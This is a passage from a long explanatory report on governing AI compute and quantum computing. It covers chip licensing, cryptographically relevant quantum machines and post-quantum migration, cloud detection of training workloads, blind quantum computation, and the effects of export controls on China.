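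The scheme also includes a sanction that nuclear inspectors never had. Under "offline licensing", which doesn't need an internet connection, a chip performs a set number of operations and then stops or slows down until its owner enters a new licence. An agency could halt a data centre by withholding the next licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version that relies on the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but a well-funded attacker might bypass it or forge licences. Secure hardware would take several years to develop. They also concede that limits on how many chips can work together are becoming less effective, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models over connections about a hundred times slower than before.

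Whoever issued the licences would have enormous power, since the same code that stops a dangerous training run could stop a competitor's or a critic's. The threshold would also be contentious. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite figures from other proposals, including an initial ceiling of 10^25 operations. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 50,000 Rubin GPUs would reach it in about eight hours. A limit at that level would stop every leading developer, as supporters of a pause want, but it would also need the support of the American and Chinese governments.

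### The American–Chinese dialogue

The two governments have agreed on much less than that. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. As Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

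*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a proposal by Robinson for immediate talks between the two countries, leading to an international AI agency by 2028. That now looks very ambitious. Governance of quantum technology is further behind, and Project Ploughshares' *Quantum realities* notes that states have no dedicated forum to discuss its security effects. But a channel for governments to communicate about incidents is cheap, requires no inspectors and could be useful in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

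## How dangerous is access to a quantum processor, and for how long?

The plans for controlling quantum computers, from the 34-qubit export threshold to an international inspectorate, assume that someone with access could do serious harm. Nobody can break a real encryption key with today's machines, and *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a review of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, notes that even the most alarming papers of 2026 agree. The value of restricting access depends on whether someone builds a large enough machine before potential victims replace their encryption, and on how many years before.

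### How large a code-breaking machine would be

Researchers estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption by writing out Shor's algorithm gate by gate, choosing an error-correcting code, and counting the qubits and hours needed. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reported in May 2025 that a million error-prone qubits could break RSA-2048, the common version of RSA that uses 617-digit numbers, in a week. Google's 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits.

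At the end of March 2026 two teams published lower estimates for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, which protect Bitcoin and much of the web. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google researchers, assumes superconducting chips. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes neutral atoms held in place by lasers, which the team's start-up, Oratomic, wants to use. In October the French company Alice & Bob published an estimate for its own "cat" qubits, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026).

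| Key | Team and year | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Google, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting | 0.1% gate errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| RSA-2048 | Google, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting | Same as 2019 |
| RSA-2048 | Oratomic, 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms | 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
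| RSA-2048 | Alice & Bob, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits | 0.05% phase flips, almost no bit flips, 1-microsecond cycle |
| 256-bit curve | Google, 2026 | Under 500,000 | About 10 minutes | Superconducting | 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| 256-bit curve | Oratomic, 2026 | About 10,000 | Almost 3 years | Neutral atoms | 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| 256-bit curve | Oratomic, 2026 | About 26,000 | 10 days | Neutral atoms | 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
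| 256-bit curve | Alice & Bob, 2026 | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits | As for its RSA figure |

The cycle is the time a machine takes for one round of error checks. The three-year figure comes from *Expert commentary* (Andersen and Greplova, 2026), written at the Dutch institute QuTech. *Expert commentary* also estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 100 years on a machine with 10,000 atoms.

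The 10,000-atom machine attracted headlines because it is the smallest, but it is also the least useful to an attacker. Multiplying qubits by days gives a rough measure of the work behind one elliptic-curve key:

- Google's 500,000 superconducting qubits for 10 minutes: about 3,500 qubit-days
- Oratomic's 26,000 atoms for 10 days: 260,000 qubit-days
- Oratomic's 10,000 atoms for three years: about 11 million qubit-days

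Atom-based machines are slow because they have to move atoms around and read them out with light, and a small machine can do few steps in parallel. In a year, Google's design could break about 52,000 keys and the 26,000-atom machine about 36. Google's progress on RSA between 2019 and 2025 is also less dramatic when running time is counted, since much of the twentyfold saving in qubits came from accepting a longer run.

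The qubits also differ. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit designed to make bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, extremely rare, which leaves mainly phase flips to correct. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that each qubit has a bit flip about once a century, far less often than anyone has measured. If it happened about once an hour, their estimate for RSA-2048 would be roughly 45,000 qubits. Their elliptic-curve figures are rougher than their RSA figures because they reused circuits designed for RSA.

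Most of the recent reductions in the number of physical qubits needed come from better error-correcting codes. Cain and colleagues use one that stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, whereas the surface code needs hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one. These codes require links between distant qubits, which are fairly easy to make with atoms that lasers can move but hard to make on a flat chip. A group in Sydney used codes of the same family to bring the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 below 100,000 physical qubits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had not checked the details, called it "serious work" in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*.

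Companies have an interest in making their hardware look promising, so I'd treat these figures with some suspicion. But the downward trend doesn't depend on any one company. In 2017 researchers thought breaking an elliptic-curve key would take more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation that flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Google's March 2026 circuits needed at most 70 to 90 million, and *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 40 million. A threshold based on today's attack could be out of date within a year, even if nobody built a better machine.

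### What the best machines can do now

Google's smaller circuit needs up to 1,200 logical qubits. According to *Quantum Horizon*, researchers have demonstrated 48 logical qubits on Quantinuum's Helios and up to 96 on a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. The largest gate-based processors have around 1,100 to 1,200 physical qubits.

Today's machines fall much further short in reliability than in number of qubits. A computation with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates has about 10^11 chances to fail, so each logical qubit can fail at most about once in a hundred billion steps. In Google's 2024 experiment on Willow, the best logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds. Helios uses 98 physical qubits to make 48 logical ones, about two each, while Google's code-breaking design uses around 400 for each. A logical qubit on Helios therefore can't do the job of one in that design.

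Even so, the remaining hundred-million-fold gap is easier to close than it sounds. By the surface-code formula given earlier, 721 physical qubits per logical qubit would be enough if gates failed once in a thousand tries. Willow's two-qubit gates failed about three times that often, and even a threefold improvement would be a huge engineering job across half a million qubits.

Neutral-atom machines are closer to the number of qubits needed but further from the speed needed. Cain and colleagues cite an array that held 6,100 atoms but didn't compute with them, and error-corrected computing on up to about 500 atoms. Each round of error checks in that error-corrected work took several milliseconds, but their estimate assumes one millisecond.

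Most estimates also leave out broken qubits. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Google's million-qubit figure assumes a perfect grid. If one qubit in a hundred doesn't work, a surface-code patch of width 25, which has 1,249 qubits, will contain about 12 dead ones. The manufacturer can't throw away imperfect patches because almost none would be perfect. Instead, the machine has to merge the checks around each dead qubit, which weakens the patch as if it were narrower. If this reduces the effective width by four, the builder needs a patch of width 29, with 1,681 qubits, or 35% more. The actual increase depends on where the defects fall. If they are rare and scattered, they look like a serious extra expense but probably not a barrier. Atoms used as qubits have no manufacturing defects, but they escape from their traps and the machine must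 replace them.

The largest number factored on quantum hardware with Shor's algorithm so far is 21, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). This record is a poor guide to how much time is left, because the algorithm is of little use on larger numbers until error correction works well, and after that the numbers could grow very quickly. Pappalardo and colleagues propose using the breaking of a 512-bit version of an older key-agreement method as a better warning sign. Ordinary computers can already break it, so a quantum demonstration would do little new harm, but it would use all the parts of an attack on RSA-2048 and take about 6,700 cat qubits.

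In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney, who produced Google's 2025 estimate, puts the chance of a code-breaking machine "within years" above 10% but not above 50%. Gidney also notes that gate errors have fallen from around 10% to around 0.1% since 1996. A 10% chance is too high for a bank or a government to ignore, but it is a much weaker reason to keep students off a 100-qubit machine today.

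### Replacing the encryption

Post-quantum cryptography already protects a lot of traffic. ML-KEM, the standardised form of CRYSTALS-Kyber, works in most web servers and browsers and in the remote-login tool OpenSSH, and Signal and iMessage use it in their designs, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Engineers are replacing digital signatures more slowly, because "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks don't threaten them. Signatures may be harder to replace, though, because many devices check software updates against a key built in by the manufacturer, and some of those devices will stay in use for decades.

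Google plans to finish its own migration to quantum-resistant encryption in 2029, and Gidney reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, is also speeding up. Governments have mostly chosen later dates. NIST plans to deprecate RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. The EU wants its members to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and Britain's cyber agency has set 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants new equipment for national security systems to comply from January 2027. Kelley (2026) reports in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* that President Trump signed two quantum orders in June 2026, one of which sets deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption. An executive order binds federal agencies and affects private companies mainly through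 what those agencies buy, so a hospital or a small bank could miss all of these dates without breaking a rule.

Migration does nothing for messages that someone has already recorded. The mathematician Michele Mosca is known for a simple way to work out the exposure. If an organisation finishes migrating in year *M*, its secrets must last *S* years and a code-breaking machine arrives in year *Q*, the stretch of recorded traffic at risk is

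*M* + *S* − *Q* years

Suppose a clinic must keep records secret for 10 years and switches to quantum-resistant encryption in 2030, and a quantum computer that can break its old encryption arrives in 2033. Everything the clinic sent from 2023 to 2030 is at risk, because it must still be secret when the machine arrives. Controls that delay the machine by a year would protect a year of that traffic, and so would switching a year earlier. But the clinic can move up the switch itself, and that protects it from every attacker, including those that no export rule can reach.

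Modern web connections use a fresh key for every session, so an attacker also needs about a thousand runs to read a thousand recorded sessions. At 36 keys a year, the 26,000-atom machine suits a spy agency that knows which conversations it wants. Faster machines would remove this limit. *Quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography* (Khattar, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of at most 37 code-breaking computers, joined only by ordinary network links, that prepares most of the calculation in advance and then finds each key in about 21 seconds. Running continuously, it could break around 1.5 million keys a year.

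Some targets can't migrate. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an early format that exposes the public key, and estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant coins are vulnerable. If the owners have lost their private keys, nobody can move the coins to safety.

The replacement encryption might also fail. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on module lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and one of the main signature standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest standard versions. Its advantage appears only as one dimension of the lattice grows, and the two standards fix that dimension at 256. CIRG expects the attack to improve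 but can't say whether it will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the migration, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the NSA in urging a fast migration, according to Chowdhary's *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (2026).

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack, found by AI, that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in production use. These results are a good reason to keep alternatives ready, but they don't justify staying with RSA, which is far easier to break on a quantum computer.

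### The circuits Google kept secret

Google's March 2026 paper gave the size of its attack on elliptic curves but left out the circuits. Gidney wrote in June 2026 about having found, about a year earlier, a much more efficient way to add two points on a curve, the step that Shor's algorithm repeats many times. Gidney wanted to publish as usual, but others objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders if a code-breaking machine came soon. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google discussed the matter with the US government and settled on a compromise.

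The compromise was a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. Google published a program that takes a secret circuit as input, runs it on 9,024 random pairs of points, checks that it adds them correctly, and counts its qubits and gates. Google ran this program inside software that produces a short certificate confirming the run and its result. Anyone could check the certificate without being able to work out the circuit from it. Of the two circuits, one used at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for each addition, and the other 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million.

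The opening post of *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a thread on NIST's public forum, asked whether anyone independent had reviewed the attack. It also expressed a general distrust of attacks whose details are secret and which no existing machine can run.

Two weeks after the paper came out, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits produced a certificate for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates at all. Google's own checking software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes two main flaws in the program:

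- It didn't check that each instruction had a valid type. Ryan used invalid codes that still made the program carry out a Toffoli gate but skip the line that counted it.
- It let one qubit serve as both input and output of the same gate. This resets the qubit to zero, which a real quantum gate can't do because every gate must be reversible, and it made the circuit much easier to write.

Ryan had forged the proof without finding a better attack on elliptic curves. Google patched the program and issued a revised paper in April, and Trail of Bits said Google's scientific claims were unaffected. For those two weeks, though, the certificate was much weaker evidence than it looked, because someone with no new circuit could have produced one just like it.

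The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, published circuits on 1 June with slightly more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Gidney says Schrottenloher worked out the main idea from an earlier Google paper that used the same multiplication technique in a different algorithm. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* reports that entrants in a public contest have since cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates for one addition by 86%. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports an open design with 893 qubits that stays within Google's gate limit.

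The case for withholding the circuits was reasonable in March. No software update can protect everyone at once, and some hardware makers may need many years to switch. Google also gave defenders the figure they needed for planning. But an attacker needs a code-breaking machine to use the circuits, and a team able to build one could probably design the circuits too. Gidney now favours open publication for three reasons: announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

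Publication also makes mistakes easier to find. Ryan could find the flaws only because Google had released the checking program with good documentation. Researchers can check a circuit much more thoroughly once it is public. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) does this for attacks on RSA-2048 and a standard elliptic curve, using a language that lets a computer verify the resource counts. Trail of Bits compares Google's approach with normal practice in computer security, where researchers publish the details about 30 days after a fix becomes available. That practice fits badly here because the fix has been available since 2024, but many organisations will need another decade to install it. An embargo that long was never realistic, so open publication seems the better rule for circuits.

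Publication makes access controls more important in one respect. Good circuits are already free to download, so a customer who rents a code-breaking machine in the 2030s won't need a team of specialists, and the remaining barrier will be getting time on the machine.

### What access control buys

If most organisations migrate to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 and the first code-breaking quantum computer arrives in 2033, access to it will still be valuable to thieves and spies, because recorded traffic, old devices and dormant bitcoins will remain vulnerable. But there will be few such machines at first, and their operators can check customers without extending the checks to people who use smaller machines. Export controls could add some delay, though each year of delay would protect less as the recorded secrets aged.

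If the machine arrives in 2030 and migration takes until 2035, live bank connections and software updates will be exposed as well. Access control would then matter far more, and the case for strict export rules would be strongest. But a rival state with its own machine wouldn't need a licence or an account, so export controls would help against it only to the extent that they slowed the building of that machine.

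For cloud screening, run time matters more than qubit count. A ten-minute attack would cost $960 at IBM's 2025 price of $96 a minute. A code-breaking machine would surely cost more to rent, but the job could still look like an ordinary purchase. Limiting the length of each job wouldn't help much. The cat-qubit attack on RSA-2048 consists of about ten runs of under eight hours each, and *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* studies how to recover an elliptic-curve key from dozens of shorter ones. Providers would do better to check who their customers are, starting well before their machines can run tens of millions of reliable gates.

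Late migration to post-quantum encryption also makes concentrated ownership more worrying, because rules about customers wouldn't restrain the first owner of a code-breaking machine. Migrating early removes most of that owner's advantage and doesn't require agreement on who may own quantum computers. People worried about a quantum monopoly therefore have at least as much reason to care about old encryption in hospitals and ministries as about who holds shares in quantum companies.

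Supporters of open access have the better argument about today's machines. Current evidence on code-breaking doesn't justify keeping a student, or a university in a poor country, away from a processor with 16 or even 100 qubits. That could change within a few years, so it would be unwise to promise open access to every future machine.

Joint oversight would be most useful if migration to post-quantum cryptography ran late, because inspectors could at least confirm who had a large quantum computer and what it could do. But governments could get much of the benefit sooner by agreeing on migration dates, as Kop's G7 plan proposes, and by paying for the migration in places that can't afford it.

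## Can a cloud operator tell what its machines are used for?

When a rule depends on what a customer runs, a cloud operator needs to know more than who the customer is. An AI cloud operator can measure how much computing a customer uses and can probably tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, but it usually can't tell what the model is for. Quantum operators can currently learn more because they receive the customer's whole program in readable form. They could lose that access if blind quantum computation, which hides the program from the operator, becomes practical.

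### What an AI cloud knows without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) draws on six interviews with cloud companies, and on their privacy policies, to establish what providers know about their clients:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the client claims to be |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computing the client can have done |
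| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many chips are working on one job |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Whether the job resembles training |
| Code, data and model settings | Normally not | What the client is building |

Even a client who gives a false name can hardly falsify the billing record, which limits how much computation the client can have done. A provider that rents out 760 H200s for 90 days, for example, can rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on them, even if it knows nothing else about the job.

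Usage patterns give further clues. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange results in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A popular chatbot receives requests from outside all day, and its load rises and falls with its users' waking hours.

### Telling training from running a model

Training also leaves physical traces on each chip. After computing an answer, the chip works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as computing the answer. It then updates the parameters.

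Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a GPU's built-in sensors are enough to recognise machine-learning training. They took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models. A classifier trained on these readings separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, recognising about 99% of training runs and wrongly flagging about 3% of other jobs. The largest runs used only eight GPUs, so accuracy on a cluster of 50,000 could be quite different.

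If forbidden training is rare, even a 3% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged clients are innocent. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 clients are training models after saying they wouldn't. The classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 innocent clients. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends checking only clients with enough chips to matter, asking them to declare what they are running, and following up when the measurements don't match what they declared. That seems sensible, because a provider can telephone a handful of large clients before it reports anyone.

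A provider can trust these sensors because its clients don't control the machines, but a government inspecting the provider can't, since the provider could send it false readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore tests an external probe clamped around the power cables of one H200. The probe recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models or did one of 25 other things, such as sitting idle. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power during the parameter update, when the chip waits for its memory.

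A single power meter might let an inspector monitor a large data centre, where putting a probe on every chip would be impractical. When thousands of GPUs train together, they alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as its speed changes. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no training would still set off about three alarms a day unless inspectors combined the results.

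This evidence is weaker than the tests on real chips because Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power data. Their meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

Clients who disguise their work are harder to catch. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. But in small-scale training, the only disguise that worked well against Kimpson and colleagues' detector took roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result. Someone training a very large model would find it hard to pay for that much extra compute.

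### What the measurements leave out

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers get more out of their models by using more compute for each answer. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction, since much of the training consists of the model generating answers.

The US rule of November 2026 mostly avoids this problem because it counts a client's computing power regardless of use, but it exempts recommender systems. The 2026 tests sorted jobs into training, inference and everything else, so they don't show whether a provider could tell a recommender from a language model. Earlier researchers distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy, which suggests it might be possible, at least when clients aren't disguising their jobs. A provider would probably have to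 rely on the client's declaration and ask questions if the measurements looked odd.

None of these methods reveals what a job is for. A model that designs medicines and one that designs poisons can use the same number of chips in the same way. *Governing Through the Cloud* found that providers could not verify such details without reading the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines how hardware could confirm particular facts about a job while keeping the code and data confidential. Someone would still have to decide which facts make a job dangerous.

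Power readings don't identify a client's owner, and resellers and holding companies can hide who that is. When a client divides its work among several providers, none of them can see the total unless they share records, which privacy law and commercial rivalry discourage.

### A quantum circuit is readable before it runs

A quantum cloud operator can read, copy and store a client's circuit before running it, because the user sends it as an ordinary list of gates. The operator therefore sees much more of a client's work today than an AI cloud normally does. Participants in the SURF workshop worried about enforcement partly because, as Lane and colleagues report, observing a quantum algorithm while it runs disrupts it. Measuring the qubits halfway through would destroy the superposition and spoil the result, but the operator doesn't need to do this to see the circuit.

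A cloud operator can rule out some uses of a job from the size of its circuit. The smallest published circuit for the core step of an attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve uses 893 qubits, and the whole attack takes tens of millions of Toffoli gates. If a job uses 100 qubits and a few thousand gates, the operator can be sure that it isn't breaking such a key, however the user describes it.

An operator can learn more from a program's structure. Shor's algorithm consists mostly of long blocks of modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders), which look quite different from a typical chemistry simulation. The constants in those blocks depend on the number or public key under attack, so a specialist could often work out whose key it was.

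A quantum circuit doesn't show why someone wants the answer. A company testing its own old cryptographic key and a thief attacking the same key could submit identical circuits. A chemistry circuit may reveal the molecule but not whether the client wants a medicine or a weapon. Many programs also do part of their work on the user's own computer, so the operator receives only parts of them. The same computation can also be written as many different circuits, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can decide in general whether two circuits do the same thing.

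Software can recognize the algorithms in ordinary quantum computing traffic fairly well. On the Open Quantum platform, for example, it matched more than two thirds of the circuits to textbook algorithms. But most of those circuits were tiny, and their users had little reason to hide anything.

### How blind quantum computation hides a step

A drug company may not want a cloud provider to learn which molecule it is studying. *Universal Blind Quantum Computation* (Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi, 2008) shows how the company could keep this secret. The server entangles a large grid of qubits and measures them one at a time, each at a particular angle. These angles make up the program, in place of a list of gates, so the company has to hide them.

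Suppose the client wants the server to measure one qubit at 90 degrees:

1. The client picks a secret angle at random from the eight multiples of 45 degrees, say 225. It prepares a qubit at that angle and sends it to the server.
2. The client tosses a coin. Heads adds 180 degrees to the instruction, and tails adds nothing. Suppose it comes up heads.
3. The client tells the server to measure at 90 + 225 + 180 = 495 degrees, which is the same direction as 135.
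4. The server measures and reports 0 or 1. Because the coin came up heads, the client flips the answer.

The client gets the same result as if the server had measured an unrotated qubit at 90 degrees, because the 225 degrees in the instruction cancel the 225 already in the qubit. The extra 180 degrees only swap the two outcomes, and the client swaps them back.

The server knows only that it had to measure at 135 degrees, and this instruction fits every possible step equally well. Half of the eight possibilities are:

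| Step the client intended | Secret angle if tails | Secret angle if heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 135° | 315° |
| 45° | 90° | 270° |
| 90° | 45° | 225° |
| 135° | 0° | 180° |

The server also holds the qubit, but the coin toss makes it useless to try to measure the secret angle. In every row, the two possible angles are equally likely and point in opposite directions. Such a mixture looks completely random whichever row it comes from, so the instruction and the qubit together carry no information about the intended step.

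In a full computation, the client does this for every qubit and adjusts later angles based on earlier results. It can also hide test qubits with known answers among the others to catch a server that cheats. The privacy doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so a faster computer can't undo it. But the server learns the grid's dimensions, which set an upper limit on the size of the computation.

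Broadbent and colleagues name factoring as a main application. The server's operator could help a client break an RSA key without knowing that the machine was factoring.

### What laboratories have achieved

The first experiments used photons. *Blind Quantum Computation on a Modular Superconducting Processor* (Song, Knörzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment that ran very small algorithms on four photons. Photons travel well but are hard to store, so later experiments combined them with qubits that stay in place. In a 2024 experiment described in *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), the server stored information in a calcium ion, while a strontium ion emitted photons for the client to measure.

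Wei, Stas and colleagues (2024), in *Universal distributed blind quantum computing with solid-state qubits*, used defects in diamond to build two small servers at Harvard. They demonstrated a set of hidden gates from which a client could build any quantum program. About 0.12 bits of information leaked about the choice of whether to entangle qubits on the two servers, when one full bit would have revealed it. The photon step succeeded only about once in a thousand attempts for a simple rotation and once in a hundred thousand for the gate between servers.

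Song and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, built a server and a client with three superconducting qubits each. The server prepared the entangled qubits and passed them to the client, which did all the measuring, so no information about the program went back to the server. A three-qubit algorithm gave the right answer about 80% of the time, compared with an estimated 97% for the same algorithm run openly. The blind version does worse because it needs more operations, and each can fail. The server and client were parts of a single device, so a customer in another city could not have used it.

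Distance is a serious obstacle to blind quantum computing. *Hardware requirements for trapped-ion based verifiable blind quantum computing* (2024) simulated a client 50 kilometres from an ion-trap server. Each part of the best existing equipment was good enough on its own, but the combined imperfections made a secure computation impossible, even with five qubits.

The client also needs specialized hardware. *Verifiable blind quantum computing* (van Dam, Grimbergen and Wehner, 2026) compares clients that emit photons, measure them, or rotate photons sent by the server. All three need optical equipment and a link that preserves quantum states. *Optical Quantum Computing* (2026) describes a network design called Qline that reduces the client's quantum task to rotating single qubits.

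A client with only an ordinary computer gets weaker guarantees. It can use two entangled servers that must not communicate, but it would have trouble making sure they don't. Or it can rely on a hard mathematical problem, which a better algorithm might one day solve.

Large blind computations look especially distant. *Blind Quantum Computation with a Small Quantum Server* (Lovsted and colleagues, 2026) reduces the server to one qubit for each T gate, a type of gate that takes many resources to run reliably. An attack that uses 40 million Toffoli gates to break an elliptic-curve key, at four T gates each, would still need 160 million reliable qubits, compared with around a thousand when run openly. A server can save qubits by reusing them, as the Zurich team's did, but the client must still send or receive a qubit for each hidden step. The first code-breaking quantum computers will therefore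 probably not run their attacks blind.

### Privacy for whom?

Companies with valuable secrets and people who distrust the government that controls the cloud are among those with the best reasons to want blind computation, which hides their work from the operator. An exiled newspaper that uses a rented AI model to search leaked documents has a similar interest in keeping its provider from reading its data. If an operator can inspect everyone's work, a court order or a corrupt employee can expose it, but preventing all inspection would protect thieves as well as the newspaper.

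Huizing Lemstra and Propp argue that regulators should stop trying to look inside blind computations and instead verify that the protocol is sound. Under their proposal, responsibility for misuse would shift from the operator to clients, protocol designers and the law on permitted uses. They are right that a duty to inspect would destroy blindness. But the verification these protocols offer shows the client only that the server did the work correctly, and a regulator couldn't use it to tell whether the work was legal. Huizing Lemstra and Propp also worry about AI models trained blind, but this danger is remote while nobody has shown that a quantum processor speeds up the training of large models.

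Project plans, which the SURF workshop preferred to compulsory code review, work best when the operator can compare them with evidence of the job itself. It can check a plan for a chemistry project against a readable circuit, or a plan to run a chatbot against power readings. If the job is blind, the operator can check only its size against the plan. A plan that needs 100 qubits would look suspicious if the client booked 1,500. Plans also take time to write and review, so they suit large requests better than a student's request for ten minutes of machine time.

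An operator can check a client's identity without reading the job. Even with a perfect blind protocol, the operator knows who holds the account, who pays and where the optical link leads. These checks reduce the risk of misuse but don't remove it, because a trusted client can still misuse a machine.

Limits on the amount of computing are the easiest to combine with privacy. For AI compute, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals that would take effect at 10^20 operations a second, which about 5,700 Rubin GPUs reach at their 8-bit peak. A provider can enforce such a limit using its own invoices. The drawback is that the limit applies equally to a cancer researcher and a weapons designer.

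A similar rule could work for blind quantum computation because the server always learns the maximum size of the job. An operator could let anyone run blind jobs on up to a few hundred reliable qubits and accept larger ones only from clients it had checked thoroughly. A limit on qubits would be harder to evade than a limit on time, since an attacker can divide some attacks into shorter runs but can't join small processors that have no quantum link. The test qubits take up space too, so the operator would turn away some harmless jobs. It would also have to revise the limit often, because code-breaking circuits keep getting smaller.

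## Do export controls hold rivals back, and at what cost?

Export controls achieve little if buyers can get equivalent hardware elsewhere. Most of the evidence concerns China, the main target of American controls on both AI chips and quantum equipment. China has far less AI compute than the United States, and the controls are very probably part of the reason. But Chinese developers have bought, smuggled, rented or made enough chips to keep their best models only about three months behind. There is less evidence on quantum equipment, and Chinese companies already make the kind of refrigerators that Western governments wanted to withhold.

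### How much AI compute China has

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated each source of China's compute separately, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
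|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A little over half of the total came from smuggled and rented chips, the two ways around the chip controls. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need, gave almost the same total, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. Without the rented chips, the share is about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure.

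Overseas clusters are the largest source and also the least certain. ChinaTalk added up the known ones, such as one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, and then allowed for unreported ones. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because the data would have to travel too far. That seems too pessimistic, since the chips exchange their results inside the data centre, so the distance to Shenzhen hardly matters. Chips spread over many sites would be a bigger obstacle. The November 2026 rule on remote access came too late to affect any of these numbers.

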